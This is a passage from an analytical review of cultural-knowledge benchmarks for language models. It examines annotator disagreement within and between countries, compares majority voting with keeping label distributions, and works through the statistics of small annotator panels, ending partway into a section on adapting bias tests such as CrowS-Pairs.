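Eight models, none newer than 2025, answered the questions with the region named. They got 13.4% to 20.9% fully right and 10.6% to 17.8% wrong, and the remaining 61% to 75% of replies earned half credit. In a sample of 100 half-credit replies from Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 added to the gold answer, one left part of it out, and ten did both. Even accurate additions lose marks, so the low share of fully right answers mostly reflects replies that went beyond the gold answer, with either padding or real exceptions to the custom.

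In the second test, the models answered 79 multiple-choice questions that didn't name a region. All eight picked Central India's answer most often, 25% to 29% of the time. They picked West India's and East India's answers less than 20% of the time each, which is the share each region would get if the choices were even. Madhusudan and colleagues suggest a plausible explanation, that Hindi dominates Indian text online and Bollywood shapes the image of India.

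Their significance test overstates the evidence because it treats each of the 30 times a model answered a question as independent, when a model that prefers an answer will keep choosing it. If each question is counted once, even the most lopsided result (Gemini's 28.8% for Central India) falls just short of the paper's threshold for significance. All eight models lean the same way, which is somewhat reassuring, but they probably learned from much of the same text. An even choice among regions is also an odd standard, because their populations differ and a model that always gave India's most common answer would favour the populous ones.

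### People judging their own country

*Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) reports 4,098 judgments about 63 scenarios from 200 people recruited through Prolific in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each scenario, adapted from NormAd, offers two actions, one that follows a local custom and one that follows a personal preference. In one, a guest at a home in Brazil can accept coffee as a gesture of hospitality or decline it to avoid caffeine late in the day. Participants said what they would do themselves and what most people would consider appropriate.

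Some scenarios were set in the participant's own country, some in a nearby one and some in a distant one. Agreement here means the share of people who chose the more popular of the two actions.

| Setting | Would follow the custom themselves | Think following it is appropriate | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own country | 66.0% | 69.3% | 80–81% |
| Nearby country | 74.5% | 77.7% | 89–91% |
| Distant country | 79.3% | 73.9% | 88–89% |

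People agreed least about their own country. Borah and colleagues suggest this is because people see more variety in their own group than in others, which psychologists have found before. This explanation covers two processes. Insiders know the exceptions, such as the aunt who is offended when a guest refuses coffee and the one who doesn't care, while outsiders don't know them and fall back on a simple picture of the place.

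A third explanation, at least as likely, is that outsiders relied on the labels in the instructions. Participants were told that Choice A "follows the local social or cultural expectation" and that Choice B follows the actor's preference, although an appendix contradicts this by stating that the letters had no fixed meaning in the survey. A Briton asked what Afghans consider appropriate when entering a house could simply go by the label, while an Afghan could overrule it from experience. If outsiders did go by the label, their agreement measures how well they read the instructions.

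The label may also have been wrong. In nearly a third of answers about their own country, people rejected the labelled custom as the appropriate action. The Australian guide behind NormAd may be out of date or oversimplified in ways that only locals could notice.

The size of the gap also calls for caution. The published examples contain many percentages like 20%, 60% and 83.3%, which suggest groups of about five or six people. In groups that small, the more popular option gets a large share even by chance. If people chose by tossing a coin, the average agreement would be 69% in a group of five and 75% in a group of two. So the comparison is fair only if the groups were about the same size in all three settings. The insiders and outsiders also judged largely different scenarios, since the study had no participants from Afghanistan, Nepal or Zimbabwe to judge those countries from the inside.

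If 200 people each answered two questions about each of seven scenarios, they would make 2,800 judgments, so the total of 4,098 must include something else.

The answers to individual scenarios are more persuasive than the averages. Among the Brazilians asked about the late coffee, 80% thought accepting it was appropriate, but only 20% would accept it themselves. In a scenario about letting a friend jump a queue, 60% to 80% thought it appropriate to put the friendship first, but at most 20% would do so. These figures are rough because the groups were so small. Still, a benchmark based on the question "what do people in Brazil do?" would record that they accept the coffee and let the friend jump the queue, even though most of the people who gave those answers would do neither.

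The gap between what people choose for themselves and what they consider appropriate differs in direction between countries. Across all the scenarios, Brazilians chose the personal preference for themselves 42% of the time and considered it appropriate 30% of the time. South Africans chose it for themselves 34% of the time and considered it appropriate 41% of the time. So a question about oneself can't reliably replace a question about the norm, or the other way round. Test makers have to decide which they want to measure, and few ask both questions.

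### Recruiting outsiders and emigrants

Whatever its cause, higher agreement among outsiders is a problem for agreement rules. If nine in ten outsiders and eight in ten insiders give the common answer, a rule that requires four of five annotators to agree will accept 92% of the outsiders' questions and 74% of the insiders'. A test maker who wants to keep more questions, or to report a better kappa, therefore has an incentive to hire people who know less about the place.

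This is more likely to happen for practical reasons than on purpose. *Mind the Gesture* (2025), a test of whether models recognise offensive gestures, covers 85 countries. Recruiting in all of them wasn't possible, so people from the same United Nations region judged each gesture. Five people labelled each gesture-country pair, and the 268 annotators came from 51 countries. In Borah and colleagues' study, neighbours like these agreed most. Annotators were asked whether others could take offence, with religion, generations and minorities mentioned in the instructions. This probably helped them think beyond their own reactions, but it couldn't give an annotator from Peru firsthand knowledge of Paraguay.

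Emigrants are a harder case, and they matter because many of BLEND's annotators for China and Iran had lived abroad. None of these studies compares emigrants with people who stayed. If insiders disagree because they know the exceptions, emigrants should disagree about as much, at least about the country as it was when they left. But emigrants should move towards the outsiders' view as they lose contact with home if outsiders agree because they rely on a simple picture. Researchers could test these explanations by checking whether agreement among emigrants rises with years spent abroad. They may be able to start without recruiting new participants because, according to *Beyond Consensus*, the PRISM dataset of conversations between models and participants in 75 countries records both country of birth and country of residence. However, PRISM records preferences between replies and has no questions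 about birth gifts or coffee.

Annotators from the same country sometimes agree. For *Histoires Morales* (2025), a French version of a collection of short moral stories, four French annotators judged whether 500 norms suited a French background. For 98% of the norms, at most one annotator objected. They disagreed more about the immoral actions paired with the norms, splitting two against two on 7.2%. The task explains much of the contrast with Borah and colleagues. Almost anyone can accept a general moral norm, while the scenarios about coffee and queues set a custom against a reasonable wish and were bound to divide people. A claim that people agree or disagree about their culture therefore needs to specify the kind of question they were asked.

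### Volunteers in 87 countries

The larger comparisons are older, and most concern offensive language, which companies had to filter long before they worried about local customs. In *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) had people re-judge 300 items from Social Chemistry 101 and 300 from a hate speech dataset. The 1,096 volunteers came from 87 countries through LabintheWild, a website where people take part in studies to learn about themselves. For each demographic group, the researchers averaged the ratings of each item and correlated these averages with the original labels. A correlation of 1 would mean that the group's ratings rose and fell exactly in line with the original labels.

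For the judgments of everyday conduct from Social Chemistry 101, the range within each trait was as follows:

| Trait | Least similar group | Most similar group |
|---|---|---|
| Country lived in longest | Latin America, 0.45 | English-speaking countries, 0.76 |
| Education | Professional school, 0.53 | College, 0.74 |
| Ethnicity | Native American, 0.59 | White, 0.73 |
| Native language | Not English, 0.62 | English, 0.76 |
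| Age, from 10 to 70 | 40 to 50, 0.62 | 20 to 30, 0.74 |
| Men and women | Men, 0.73 | Women, 0.74 |

Results vary most by country and differ very little between men and women. English speakers agree most with the original labels, which makes sense because Americans supplied them.

Much of the range could still be an effect of group size. English-speaking countries supplied 8,289 of the ratings and Latin America 281. Averaging more ratings reduces noise, and less noisy averages tend to correlate more strongly with other measures. Inter-annotator agreement among English speakers was 0.51 on Krippendorff's alpha. If that is roughly the reliability of one person's rating, then in the extreme case where every Latin American rating fell on a different item, sampling alone would lower the correlation of 0.76 to about 0.55, even with no difference of opinion. Small groups don't always score low,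 since the Baltic group reached 0.73 with only 140 ratings, but these figures are still not a sound basis for ranking the regions.

The correlations also measure how closely each group matches one set of American labels. Two groups could both score 0.6 and still disagree with each other, because they could differ from those labels in completely different ways.

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, used far fewer items and collected far more ratings of each. They had 123 people in the United States judge the safety of the same 350 conversations between a person and a chatbot. They then removed 19 raters for poor work, which left 104 ratings per conversation, compared with the usual three to five. Some of the removed raters had rushed. Others had given every conversation the same label, which is usually a sign of carelessness but could also be the honest view of someone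 who finds chatbots harmless.

With this many ratings, the researchers could compare agreement within each racial group, and the result depended on the measure. Latino raters had the highest agreement on an index of inter-rater reliability, while White raters had the largest share choosing the most popular response. Kappa and raw agreement diverge for the same reason. A claim that one group agrees more than another is therefore incomplete without the statistic used.

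A companion set has 990 conversations and 173 raters in the United States and India, but Aroyo and colleagues concentrate on the American set and report no difference between the two countries. *SimBench* (2025) reuses the companion set to test whether models can predict how people answer. It groups the raters by country, age, gender and education, so its groups can't be used to compare the South of India with the East, or Hindus with Muslims.

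### Disagreement within and between world regions

The best evidence on how much geography matters comes from *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight regions, and each person judged how offensive 40 English social media comments were. Every comment got at least three labels from every region. The researchers then calculated how much people within a region agreed with each other and with everyone outside it.

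| Region | Agreement within the region | Agreement with other regions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.14 | 0.10 | 1.36 |
| North America | 0.14 | 0.11 | 1.31 |
| Western Europe | 0.14 | 0.11 | 1.22 |
| Arab countries | 0.13 | 0.11 | 1.17 |
| Latin America | 0.13 | 0.11 | 1.15 |
| Oceania | 0.12 | 0.10 | 1.15 |
| Indian cultural sphere | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.04 |
| Sinosphere (China and its neighbours) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1.00 |

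Davani and colleagues emphasise the ratios, several of which are statistically significant. I find the first column more striking, because it shows that two people from the same region agree barely more than chance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between people from different regions is at most 0.04 lower, and for the Indian and Chinese groups it is not measurably lower. Region has an effect, but it is small compared with the disagreement within regions.

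An earlier set of annotators had found half of the comments hard to judge, which lowers agreement everywhere. Each "region" also combines two to four countries, so agreement within a single country could be higher.

The same data show how easily small panels create apparent differences between regions. Davani and colleagues took each region's majority vote on each comment and measured how much the eight votes varied. They varied most for comments that mention religions, genders or sexual orientations, with an average standard deviation of 0.47. If "offensive" counts as 1 and "not offensive" as 0, as their examples suggest, eight coin tosses would have an average standard deviation of 0.46. So the figure could mean that each region has its own firm view of these comments, but it fits equally well if people everywhere are evenly split and three of them decide their region's vote.

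One of the published examples is a comment about transgender athletes. Arab countries, Latin America, North America and Oceania voted that it was offensive, while India, China, sub-Saharan Africa and Western Europe voted that it wasn't. This split may not need a cultural explanation, because coin tosses would divide eight regions four against four 27% of the time, and examples could be picked from over 4,500 comments.

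The later *Tears or Cheers?* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) has the same weakness to a greater degree. Native speakers of seven languages labelled scenes with the emotion each would produce. White lanterns, for example, suggest mourning to many East Asians and a peaceful evening to others. At least five people per language labelled each scene, which is a good design for comparing cultures. But the team started with some 42,000 scenes, used three language models to predict which would get different answers in different languages, and kept those with the greatest predicted differences. Any stereotypes behind the models' predictions therefore affected the selection too. The remaining 1,566 scenes are useful for detecting models that predict the same emotions for everyone, but they can't show how often cultures differ, because the team had discarded most of the scenes on which it expected cultures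 to agree.

### Country, age, gender and religion

Borah and colleagues also compared traits directly, by removing a factor from a statistical model and checking how much worse it predicted people's choices. Where the scenario took place mattered most, followed by the participant's own country. Removing the participant's age and gender made no difference, and the researchers concluded that these don't matter much.

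That last result is probably an artefact. The loss from removing age and gender was 0.00 for both questions, but with real data, removing even a column of random numbers changes the fit a little. An exact zero usually means that another part of the model still contains the same information, and this model kept a term combining the participant's demographics with those of the other person in the scenario. The comparison therefore can't show whether older and younger participants chose differently.

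*NLPositionality* is better evidence that gender matters little on average, though averages can hide items on which it matters. Among the volunteers, women gave "telling a woman what to do" a mean rating of −1.33 and men gave it −0.38, where lower numbers mean worse conduct. Age probably matters more than gender, and its effect is more complicated than a gap between generations. *Who and What?* (2026), a reanalysis of two American-style datasets of harmful language, found that openly hateful words had little effect on how far younger annotators' ratings diverged, but that this effect grew with annotators' age.

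One of that paper's findings also contradicts an earlier analysis by Pei and Jurgens, who built one of the datasets. The paper suggests that the results differ because the new analysis accounts for each annotator's personal tendency to rate high or low. This matters for every comparison here. If three members of a 20-person group call everything offensive, the group will look sensitive unless the analysis accounts for those three. Few of the studies that compare countries make this adjustment.

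Religion is the biggest gap in these comparisons. Santy and colleagues give a few examples, such as Christians rating church attendance as good (1.33) and Buddhists rating it as okay (0.00). They also print a comment about Iran's Supreme Court and women's rights that the Jewish group rated as hate speech and the Muslim group did not. The researchers chose these items to illustrate disagreement, and the table gives no variance for the Jewish rating, which suggests that it came from one person. INDICA, *D3CODE* and Borah and colleagues don't compare religions. This is a serious omission for India or Nigeria, where neighbours of different faiths may disagree more sharply on a question about festivals than people from different regions do.

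Grouping people by moral values gives mixed results. Davani and colleagues sorted their participants into six clusters using a questionnaire about values such as loyalty, authority and care. Members of one cluster agreed with each other more than people in any region did (0.18). Members of another, who rejected most of the moral statements, agreed with each other less (0.07) than with people outside the cluster.

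Country and region have the strongest support as ways to divide annotators, ahead of gender and probably age. This isn't strong support for treating a country as a unit, because the one study that measured disagreement both within and between regions found far more within them.

### The limits of small online panels

Some recent datasets describe their annotators in great detail but have very few of them. *MFTCXplain* (2025), a test of moral reasoning about hate speech, had one annotator each for Persian, Italian and English, and two for Portuguese, from different parts of Brazil. Each annotator filled in surveys on income, sexual orientation, politics, religion, personality and moral values. Keeping such detailed records is good practice, but one person is too few to represent Persian speakers.

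Studies that use volunteers can recruit more annotators, but the volunteers may be disproportionately young. Roughly three-quarters of the conduct ratings in *NLPositionality* came from people under 30. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) later reused the hate-speech half of that data, which by then had 1,082 annotators, and counted 253 with a college education and 614 without. Many of those without one were presumably too young to have finished college. The same paper describes a dataset whose 262 annotators filled quotas meant to resemble the American population, which makes it a better basis for claims about Americans but not for claims about anyone else.

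*D3CODE* also filtered its panels by language, accepting only people who said they read and wrote English very well. Annotators from Oceania, North America and Western Europe still chose "I do not understand this message" for about 6% of comments, compared with about 2% for those from sub-Saharan Africa and the Sinosphere. Some annotators in the regions with the lower rate probably guessed, or didn't like to admit confusion in a paid task, since they are unlikely to understand American internet arguments better than North Americans do. Davani and colleagues removed the "do not understand" answers before comparing regions, but the guesses remained. Guessing lowers agreement, which may partly explain the Sinosphere's low agreement.

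With only three or five annotators per group, groups can look different when they aren't. Recruiting through English-language websites makes groups look more alike than they are, because a graduate in Lagos and a graduate in Delhi who both do surveys for money may share habits that other people in their countries don't. Correcting for that would require recruiting offline and in local languages, which none of these studies attempted.

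## Experiments on majority votes and preserved disagreement

Suppose a test maker gets past the problems of small online panels and recruits 100 people who really do represent the invented country, where 60% of families give clothes for a birth and 40% give sweets. The answers come back 60 to 40. The test maker then has at least five options:

- Take a majority vote. Clothes becomes the gold answer. Consensus theory's weighted vote also ends in a single answer.
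- Drop the question. If the rule is that 80% must agree, the benchmark ends up with no question about birth gifts.
- Keep the response distribution. The benchmark stores 0.6 for clothes and 0.4 for sweets and compares a model's answers with those shares.
- Model each annotator. A program learns to predict what each of the 100 people would say to a new question. Developers can still count the predicted votes, but they can also see who would disagree.
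- Choose a panel by group. In *jury learning*, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, a developer decides who should sit on a jury, and a program predicts how annotators with those characteristics would vote.

Jury learning requires the developer to decide openly whose views count, and that decision can determine the result. Suppose 40% of a country's people live in cities, where 70% give sweets and the rest give clothes, and the other 60% live in villages, where only 20% give sweets. Across the whole country, 40% give sweets. A jury that matches the population will therefore tend to favour clothes, but a jury of eight city residents and two villagers will tend to favour sweets by six to four.

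### Accuracy and distance from the distribution

The usual score is accuracy, the share of a model's answers that match the gold answer. If the test maker keeps the distribution, a common score is the distance

$$d = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of people who give answer $i$ and $q_i$ is the share of the model's replies that do. It runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for no overlap. (Some papers leave out the half, which doubles every figure.) The last column below gives the chance that one reply matches one randomly chosen family.

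| Model's replies | Accuracy against "clothes" | Distance from people | Chance of matching a random family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always clothes | 100% | 0.4 | 60% |
| Clothes 60%, sweets 40% | 60% | 0 | 52% |
| Clothes 50%, sweets 50% | 50% | 0.1 | 50% |

A guest who knows nothing about the family and wants one suggestion is better off with the model that always suggests clothes. The 60/40 model would suggest sweets to two guests in five without telling them that clothes are more common. But the 60/40 model is better for writing thousands of stories set in the country or simulating a survey, because the other model would never mention sweets. Karjus (2026), in *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn*, makes the general point that an expert, a defined group and a distribution of perspectives are not interchangeable targets.

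In an ordinary chat, a model that names both gifts every time is better than either of the other two models. A test maker can give it credit by asking for the shares directly instead of sampling one-word answers and counting them.

Distance also has a weakness, as the last row of the table shows. A model that answers at random gets a distance of 0.1, much lower than the model that answers with the most common gift. On a question that splits people 90/10, the two models' ranking would reverse, so a benchmark scored this way needs questions on which people agree as well as questions on which they disagree.

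If a model always gives the majority answer, its distance from the annotators is the share of them outside the majority. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (2023) uses the same share to measure disagreement, so a three-to-two vote scores 0.4. Anyone with the vote counts can therefore calculate how far a model with perfect accuracy would be from the annotators without testing any models.

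### Whose answers a majority vote drops

Most experiments on these options use labels for hate speech, emotion or sentiment, and none of the early ones is about customs. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Davani and Díaz, 2021) measured how well each annotator in three such datasets agreed with the majority label on the items they had judged. Agreement varied between annotators, so the majority vote did not represent them all equally well. Kappa with the majority was below 0.3 for 27 of the 82 annotators who labelled disgust and for roughly 450 of the 1,481 who labelled sentiment.

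Low agreement could just be the result of careless work, so the researchers checked whether it differed between social groups. In the sentiment data, average agreement with the majority vote, measured by kappa, was 0.42 for White annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators. Agreement did not differ significantly between men and women, or among conservatives, moderates and liberals.

The racial gap is small compared with the spread within each group (a standard deviation of about 0.26). If scores are roughly normal, a randomly chosen White annotator would agree with the majority more than a randomly chosen Black annotator about 55% of the time. The significance test's reported degrees of freedom imply 2,390 annotators, but the dataset has only 1,481. The large differences between individuals are better supported than the racial gap. A majority vote drops some people's views far more often than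 others', and race explains little of that variation.

Nobody can repeat even this check on most datasets. Prabhakaran and colleagues list four levels of detail at which a dataset can be released: the majority label, the distribution of labels, each annotator's labels, and each annotator's labels with their background. Only the last would show whose answers were left out.

### Predicting individual annotators

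In *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021), the same three researchers then tested whether a model could learn from individual annotators' labels. They trained one model on the majority labels of 27,665 social media posts and another with a separate output for each of the 18 annotators. The second model shares most of its network across annotators and takes a majority vote of its own predictions only at the end.

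They had good reason to expect this to work, because majority labels can contradict each other when different people judge different posts. If one panel finds a phrase hateful and another doesn't, two posts with that phrase can get opposite labels even though every annotator was consistent.

The program with separate outputs predicted the majority label better than the ordinary one, scoring 59.5 against 57.3 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Its predicted votes were also a better guide to which posts people would disagree about than standard measures of a model's confidence. In tests on six emotions, it did worse than the ordinary program on four, though the ranges overlapped. It did better on four only after the researchers left out the 29 annotators with few labels, which is awkward for a method meant to preserve individual views.

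Counting predicted votes can also give the wrong label on easy cases. Every annotator who saw the post "It's OK to be a Nazi!!" called it hateful. The program predicted that only eight of the 18 annotators would, so it labelled the post as not hateful.

The people targeted by a comment may be a small part of any panel, so Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, built a system to estimate what they think of it. The system predicts which group a comment targets, then how annotators from that group would rate it from 0 (not at all offensive) to 4 (very offensive). Using annotators' demographics and their answers to a short survey about online life cut the average error in predicting one person's rating from 0.88 to 0.69, and the error in predicting the targeted group's average rating from 0.76 to 0.59.

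Single traits reduced the error much less. A version given only an annotator's race had an error of 0.88, the same as one given nothing about the annotator, and a version given only whether the person thought toxic posts were a problem had an error of 0.87. In Gordon's jury-learning work, as quoted by Fleisig and colleagues, the error was 0.81 when the program was given an annotator's demographics and 0.61 when it was also told which individual it was predicting. A jury seat labelled "Black woman, 35 to 44" is therefore a rough substitute for a person. Fleisig and colleagues also warn that whoever picks the jury may pick badly, and that predicted opinions can't replace recruiting people. Their annotators were American. In a country that persecutes a group, its members may not be able to identify themselves safely.

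*Federated Learning for Exploiting Annotators’ Disagreements in Natural Language Processing* (2024) introduced FLEAD, which learns from each annotator independently, without needing a single correct label. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead groups annotators by how often they agree and models each group. This did better than both majority voting and one model per annotator, and it needs less computing. It is also appealing for cultural work because the groups are based on people's answers rather than their nationality or where they live.

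### A competition in predicting disagreement

*Learning with Disagreements* is a recurring competition in which teams predict human disagreement on the same data. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) describe its third edition in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*. It had one task for predicting the distribution of labels for each item and another for predicting each individual annotator's labels.

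The dataset most relevant to culture contained 18,778 short online exchanges in nine languages, including Arabic and Hindi, which 506 people had judged as ironic or not. A simple baseline gave every exchange the most common distribution or label.

| Task on the irony data | Best system | Baseline | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the label distribution (0 to 2) | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
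| Share of individual labels predicted wrongly | 28.9% | 31.6% | 49.9% |

Systems made some progress in predicting the distribution of annotators' labels but hardly any in predicting individual annotators' labels. Only the winning team significantly beat the baseline at predicting which annotators would find a reply ironic.

Teams got different results from using demographic information. The winning team found that it added almost nothing once its system had examples of a person's earlier answers, while another team, with a smaller model, gained most from nationality and ethnicity. One explanation is that nationality helps when little else is known about a person.

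Every annotator in the competition's test data had also appeared in its training data, so the competition couldn't test whether any system would predict a new person's labels. A cultural benchmark needs to test this because its users are not its annotators. There is little evidence about customs themselves, although in Borah and colleagues' everyday scenarios, models' uncertainty matched people's only weakly.

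### Mixed results from training on disagreement

Two studies from June 2026 compared training on majority labels with training on *soft labels*, which keep the annotators' shares. They reached opposite results.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) used HateXplain, a dataset of posts that annotators labelled as hateful, offensive or neither. On posts at the boundary between hateful and offensive, the two kinds of training scored 0.605 and 0.595, a difference well within what chance could produce. A third model, with a separate output for each annotator, did worst on disputed posts. However, its average confidence in its errors on boundary cases was only 0.50, compared with 0.71 for the model trained on majority labels. Lower confidence in errors is useful if a company sends uncertain posts to a human moderator.

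The paper calls all three models strongly majority-aligned because about 70% of their predictions on disputed posts matched the majority. This is fairly weak evidence, because HateXplain has three labels per post and most disputes are therefore two against one. Copying one annotator at random would match the majority in two-thirds of those cases.

*Enthymemes* are arguments that leave a premise unstated, and people often disagree about whether a sentence contains one. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), a model trained on soft labels, which preserve annotators' disagreement, found 71% of implicit cases, compared with 61% for a model trained without them. The two models also had different training objectives, and the paper doesn't attribute the whole gain to preserving disagreement.

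Disagreement in the political data was systematic, which may explain the contrast. Majority voting labelled many implicit arguments as "none", so the minority votes helped the model find them.

These experiments changed how models were trained, so they don't show what happens when a test maker changes the scoring but not the models.

### Stable rankings and unstable labels

Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, comes closer to that, using data in which people compared replies from six chatbots. Two ordinary crowd workers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs. On 2,885 pairs, the two crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts, but the groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of those pairs. Yet ranking the six chatbots by crowd labels gave the same order as ranking them by expert labels.

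Jha's simulations suggest that the result was partly luck, so it doesn't show that it doesn't matter who annotates. Resampling the pairs displaced at least one of the six models 28% of the time. With more models spread over the same range of scores, the chance of at least one displacement rises to 86% for ten models and 99.97% for 20. Small gaps between models may therefore depend on who the annotators were. Long rankings may still be useful, since one displacement may be only two neighbours swapping near the bottom.

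The aggregation rule could matter even more. Four ways of handling ties left the models' ranking unchanged, although one of them changed the winner in almost 30% of pairs. A fifth changed the rank of four of the six models, because annotators preferred the second reply much more often than the first and this rule counted every tie against the second reply.

The comparison lacks a control because Jha doesn't compare rankings from two panels of the same kind. The two experts disagreed on half of all pairs, so the differences may come from expertise or from the ordinary variation between any two panels of two people. The study also provides no evidence about customs. A similar test of a cultural benchmark would take little work, since BLEND's vote counts are published. Someone could use them to score the same answers by majority and by distribution, then compare the rankings.

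### Telling mistakes from variation

Preserving disagreement is a bad idea if much of it is error. A benchmark that records a label split of 0.6 and 0.4 because two of five people misread the question will penalise any model that answers it correctly.

Researchers often reply that disagreement doesn't go away. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection across Arabic dialects, cites earlier work on inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In that work, disagreement persisted as researchers collected more ratings, and noise alone could not explain it. Persistence by itself doesn't rule out error, though, because if each new annotator has a 10% chance of misreading a question, the mistakes will persist too.

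Weber-Genzel and colleagues tackled the problem more directly in VariErr, a dataset they published in 2024, by asking annotators for their reasons. Leonardelli and colleagues describe two rounds of annotation. In the first, four annotators labelled 500 inference items and wrote an explanation for every label, 1,933 in all. In the second, all four judged whether each label and its explanation made sense, which gave 7,732 further judgments. A label is probably a mistake if the annotator who gave it no longer accepts it, but it is a valid alternative if annotators who chose a different label accept it.

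The gift question could go through the same two rounds. Suppose someone answered "sweets". If they explain, "I was thinking of the naming ceremony", the answer was a mistake. If they explain, "In our town you bring sweets, and the grandparents bring clothes", the answer is kept, and the test maker has also found an ambiguity in the wording.

The method transfers only partly to questions about culture. Anyone who reads English can judge whether one sentence follows from another, but a villager can't rule that a city family's custom is invalid. The second round would therefore have to ask people whether they had misunderstood the question, not whether their neighbours were right. People may also change their answers when they see that most others disagree, which would make real variation look like error.

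The 2025 competition used only the first round of VariErr, so systems earned credit for predicting annotators' mistakes as well as their considered views. One team that tied for first place on this data tried to separate ambiguous items from clear ones. It had a language model write 128 explanations per item and grouped those that supported each other. Many unconnected groups suggested that the item was ambiguous. This method can help find items with several defensible readings, but it can't identify a particular annotator's mistakes, such as those caused by tiredness.

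Reasons take more work to collect than labels, and four annotators and 500 inference items are a small sample. Still, asking for reasons is the only approach here that lets annotators say which kind of disagreement they had.

### More questions or more annotators

Keeping a distribution is only worthwhile if the panel is large enough to measure it. When the true share is $p$ and $K$ randomly chosen people answer, the standard error of the measured share is

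$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{K}}.$$

For a true share of 0.6, the standard error of the observed share is about 0.22 with five annotators and 0.10 with 25. With only five, a 60/40 split can easily look like 80/20.

Small panels also bias the distance score. A model that answers exactly 60/40 should be at zero, but its measured distance from a handful of people will nearly always be higher:

| Annotators | Standard error of the share | Average measured distance, 60/40 model | Average measured distance, "always clothes" |
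|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.40 |

With one annotator per question, the model that ignores the minority appears to match the population more closely. Using more annotators per question helps, but adding questions doesn't, because the bias is the same on each one.

Accuracy behaves differently because a few wrong gold answers add noise to every model's score, and adding questions averages much of it out. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings were more stable when annotators rated a set of documents once than when they rated half as many documents twice. The study had at most three ratings per item. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a similar result for large budgets, under particular assumptions about two-way comparisons.

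In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) used simulations to examine the trade-off. They generated artificial human answers with the same patterns of disagreement as five real datasets. Model A drew its answers from the same distribution as the simulated people, and model B from a version with added noise. The researchers looked for the smallest number of ratings needed to show reliably that A was better, and the best way to divide those ratings between items and people.

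One of the datasets was *D3CODE*, the 21-country collection of judgments about offensive comments, which makes these the most relevant results for culture. They still concern offence, not custom. With 30% noise in model B, the results were as follows:

| Score | Ratings needed | Annotators per comment, clearest difference (lowest p-value) | Comments that leaves | Annotators per comment, narrowest confidence interval |
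|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the commonest label | 2,500 | 2 | 1,250 | 1 |
| Distance from the distribution | 1,000 | 140 | about 7 | 7 |
| Number of comments on which each model is closer | 2,500 | 60 | about 42 | 1 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of mismatch | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 100 |

In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for Google, Korn and Welty (2026) recommend using more items to study the majority answer and more raters to study the range of opinion. They say the usual three to five raters are often too few and that more than ten are often necessary.

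The first half of that advice is well supported. The number ten is less certain because it is based on p-values. If the aim is a narrow confidence interval around the difference between the models, the best number of annotators per comment for the distance score in the same simulations is seven, not 140.

Seven comments would also make a poor cultural benchmark. They are enough in the simulation because model B's answers contain the same proportion of noise on every item, so any small set of items will reveal it. A real model may answer questions about birth gifts in Ethiopia correctly and questions about funerals incorrectly, and seven questions could easily leave out one of those topics. Pandita and colleagues didn't test their recommendations on newly collected data because they couldn't afford to collect it. The simulator also treats an item's raters as interchangeable. A follow-up, *Improving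 Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026), models the annotators as well.

The number of annotators needed per item also depends on how the label distribution will be used. Kohli's *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* used inference items with 100 ratings each. Models trained on labels from about ten people per item came close to the best match with the overall distribution, but models needed labels from 20 to 50 people per item to learn which items divide people.

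One way to limit annotation costs is to concentrate ratings on the items where people disagree. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) proposes assigning more annotators to items that a model predicts will be divisive. However, the predictions correlated only moderately with the actual spread of ratings, and they often underestimated disagreement on items where people took opposite sides, which most need additional annotators.

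It seems safer to choose how many people to ask based on the answers they give. A test maker could ask five people and add 20 more whenever the five split. Dai and colleagues did this on a smaller scale in their test of emotional reactions in seven languages, asking two more people when five native speakers produced no majority. But they wanted a majority label, so they used the extra answers to settle the disagreement instead of measuring it.

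Comparing groups takes even more annotators per item. *Are we chasing ghosts?* could link disagreement to groups of annotators only across whole datasets, not for single items, because so few datasets have many annotators per item. INDICA has five annotators per region. If two regions both split 60/40 on a question, the difference between their measured shares would have a standard error of 0.31, so the regions could appear to have opposite majorities by chance. Panels of 25 would cut the standard error to 0.14, but the same number of answers would then cover 122 questions instead of 611.

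## What happens when bias tests move between cultures

Writing a bias test requires deciding which groups people stereotype and how an unprejudiced model would answer. In the best-known tests, both judgments come from the United States. Other teams have since adapted these tests for Korea, Japan, Bangladesh and elsewhere, mostly keeping the design and changing the content. These adaptations are the closest we have to an experiment on how culture affects bias scores.

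### Sentence pairs and questions without an answer

Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020), in *CrowS-Pairs*, paid workers in the United States to write pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention. One sentence is about a discovery that "you wouldn't expect from a female astrophysicist", and its partner has "male" instead. A program hides each shared word in turn, records the probability that the model gives to that word, and adds up the logarithms:

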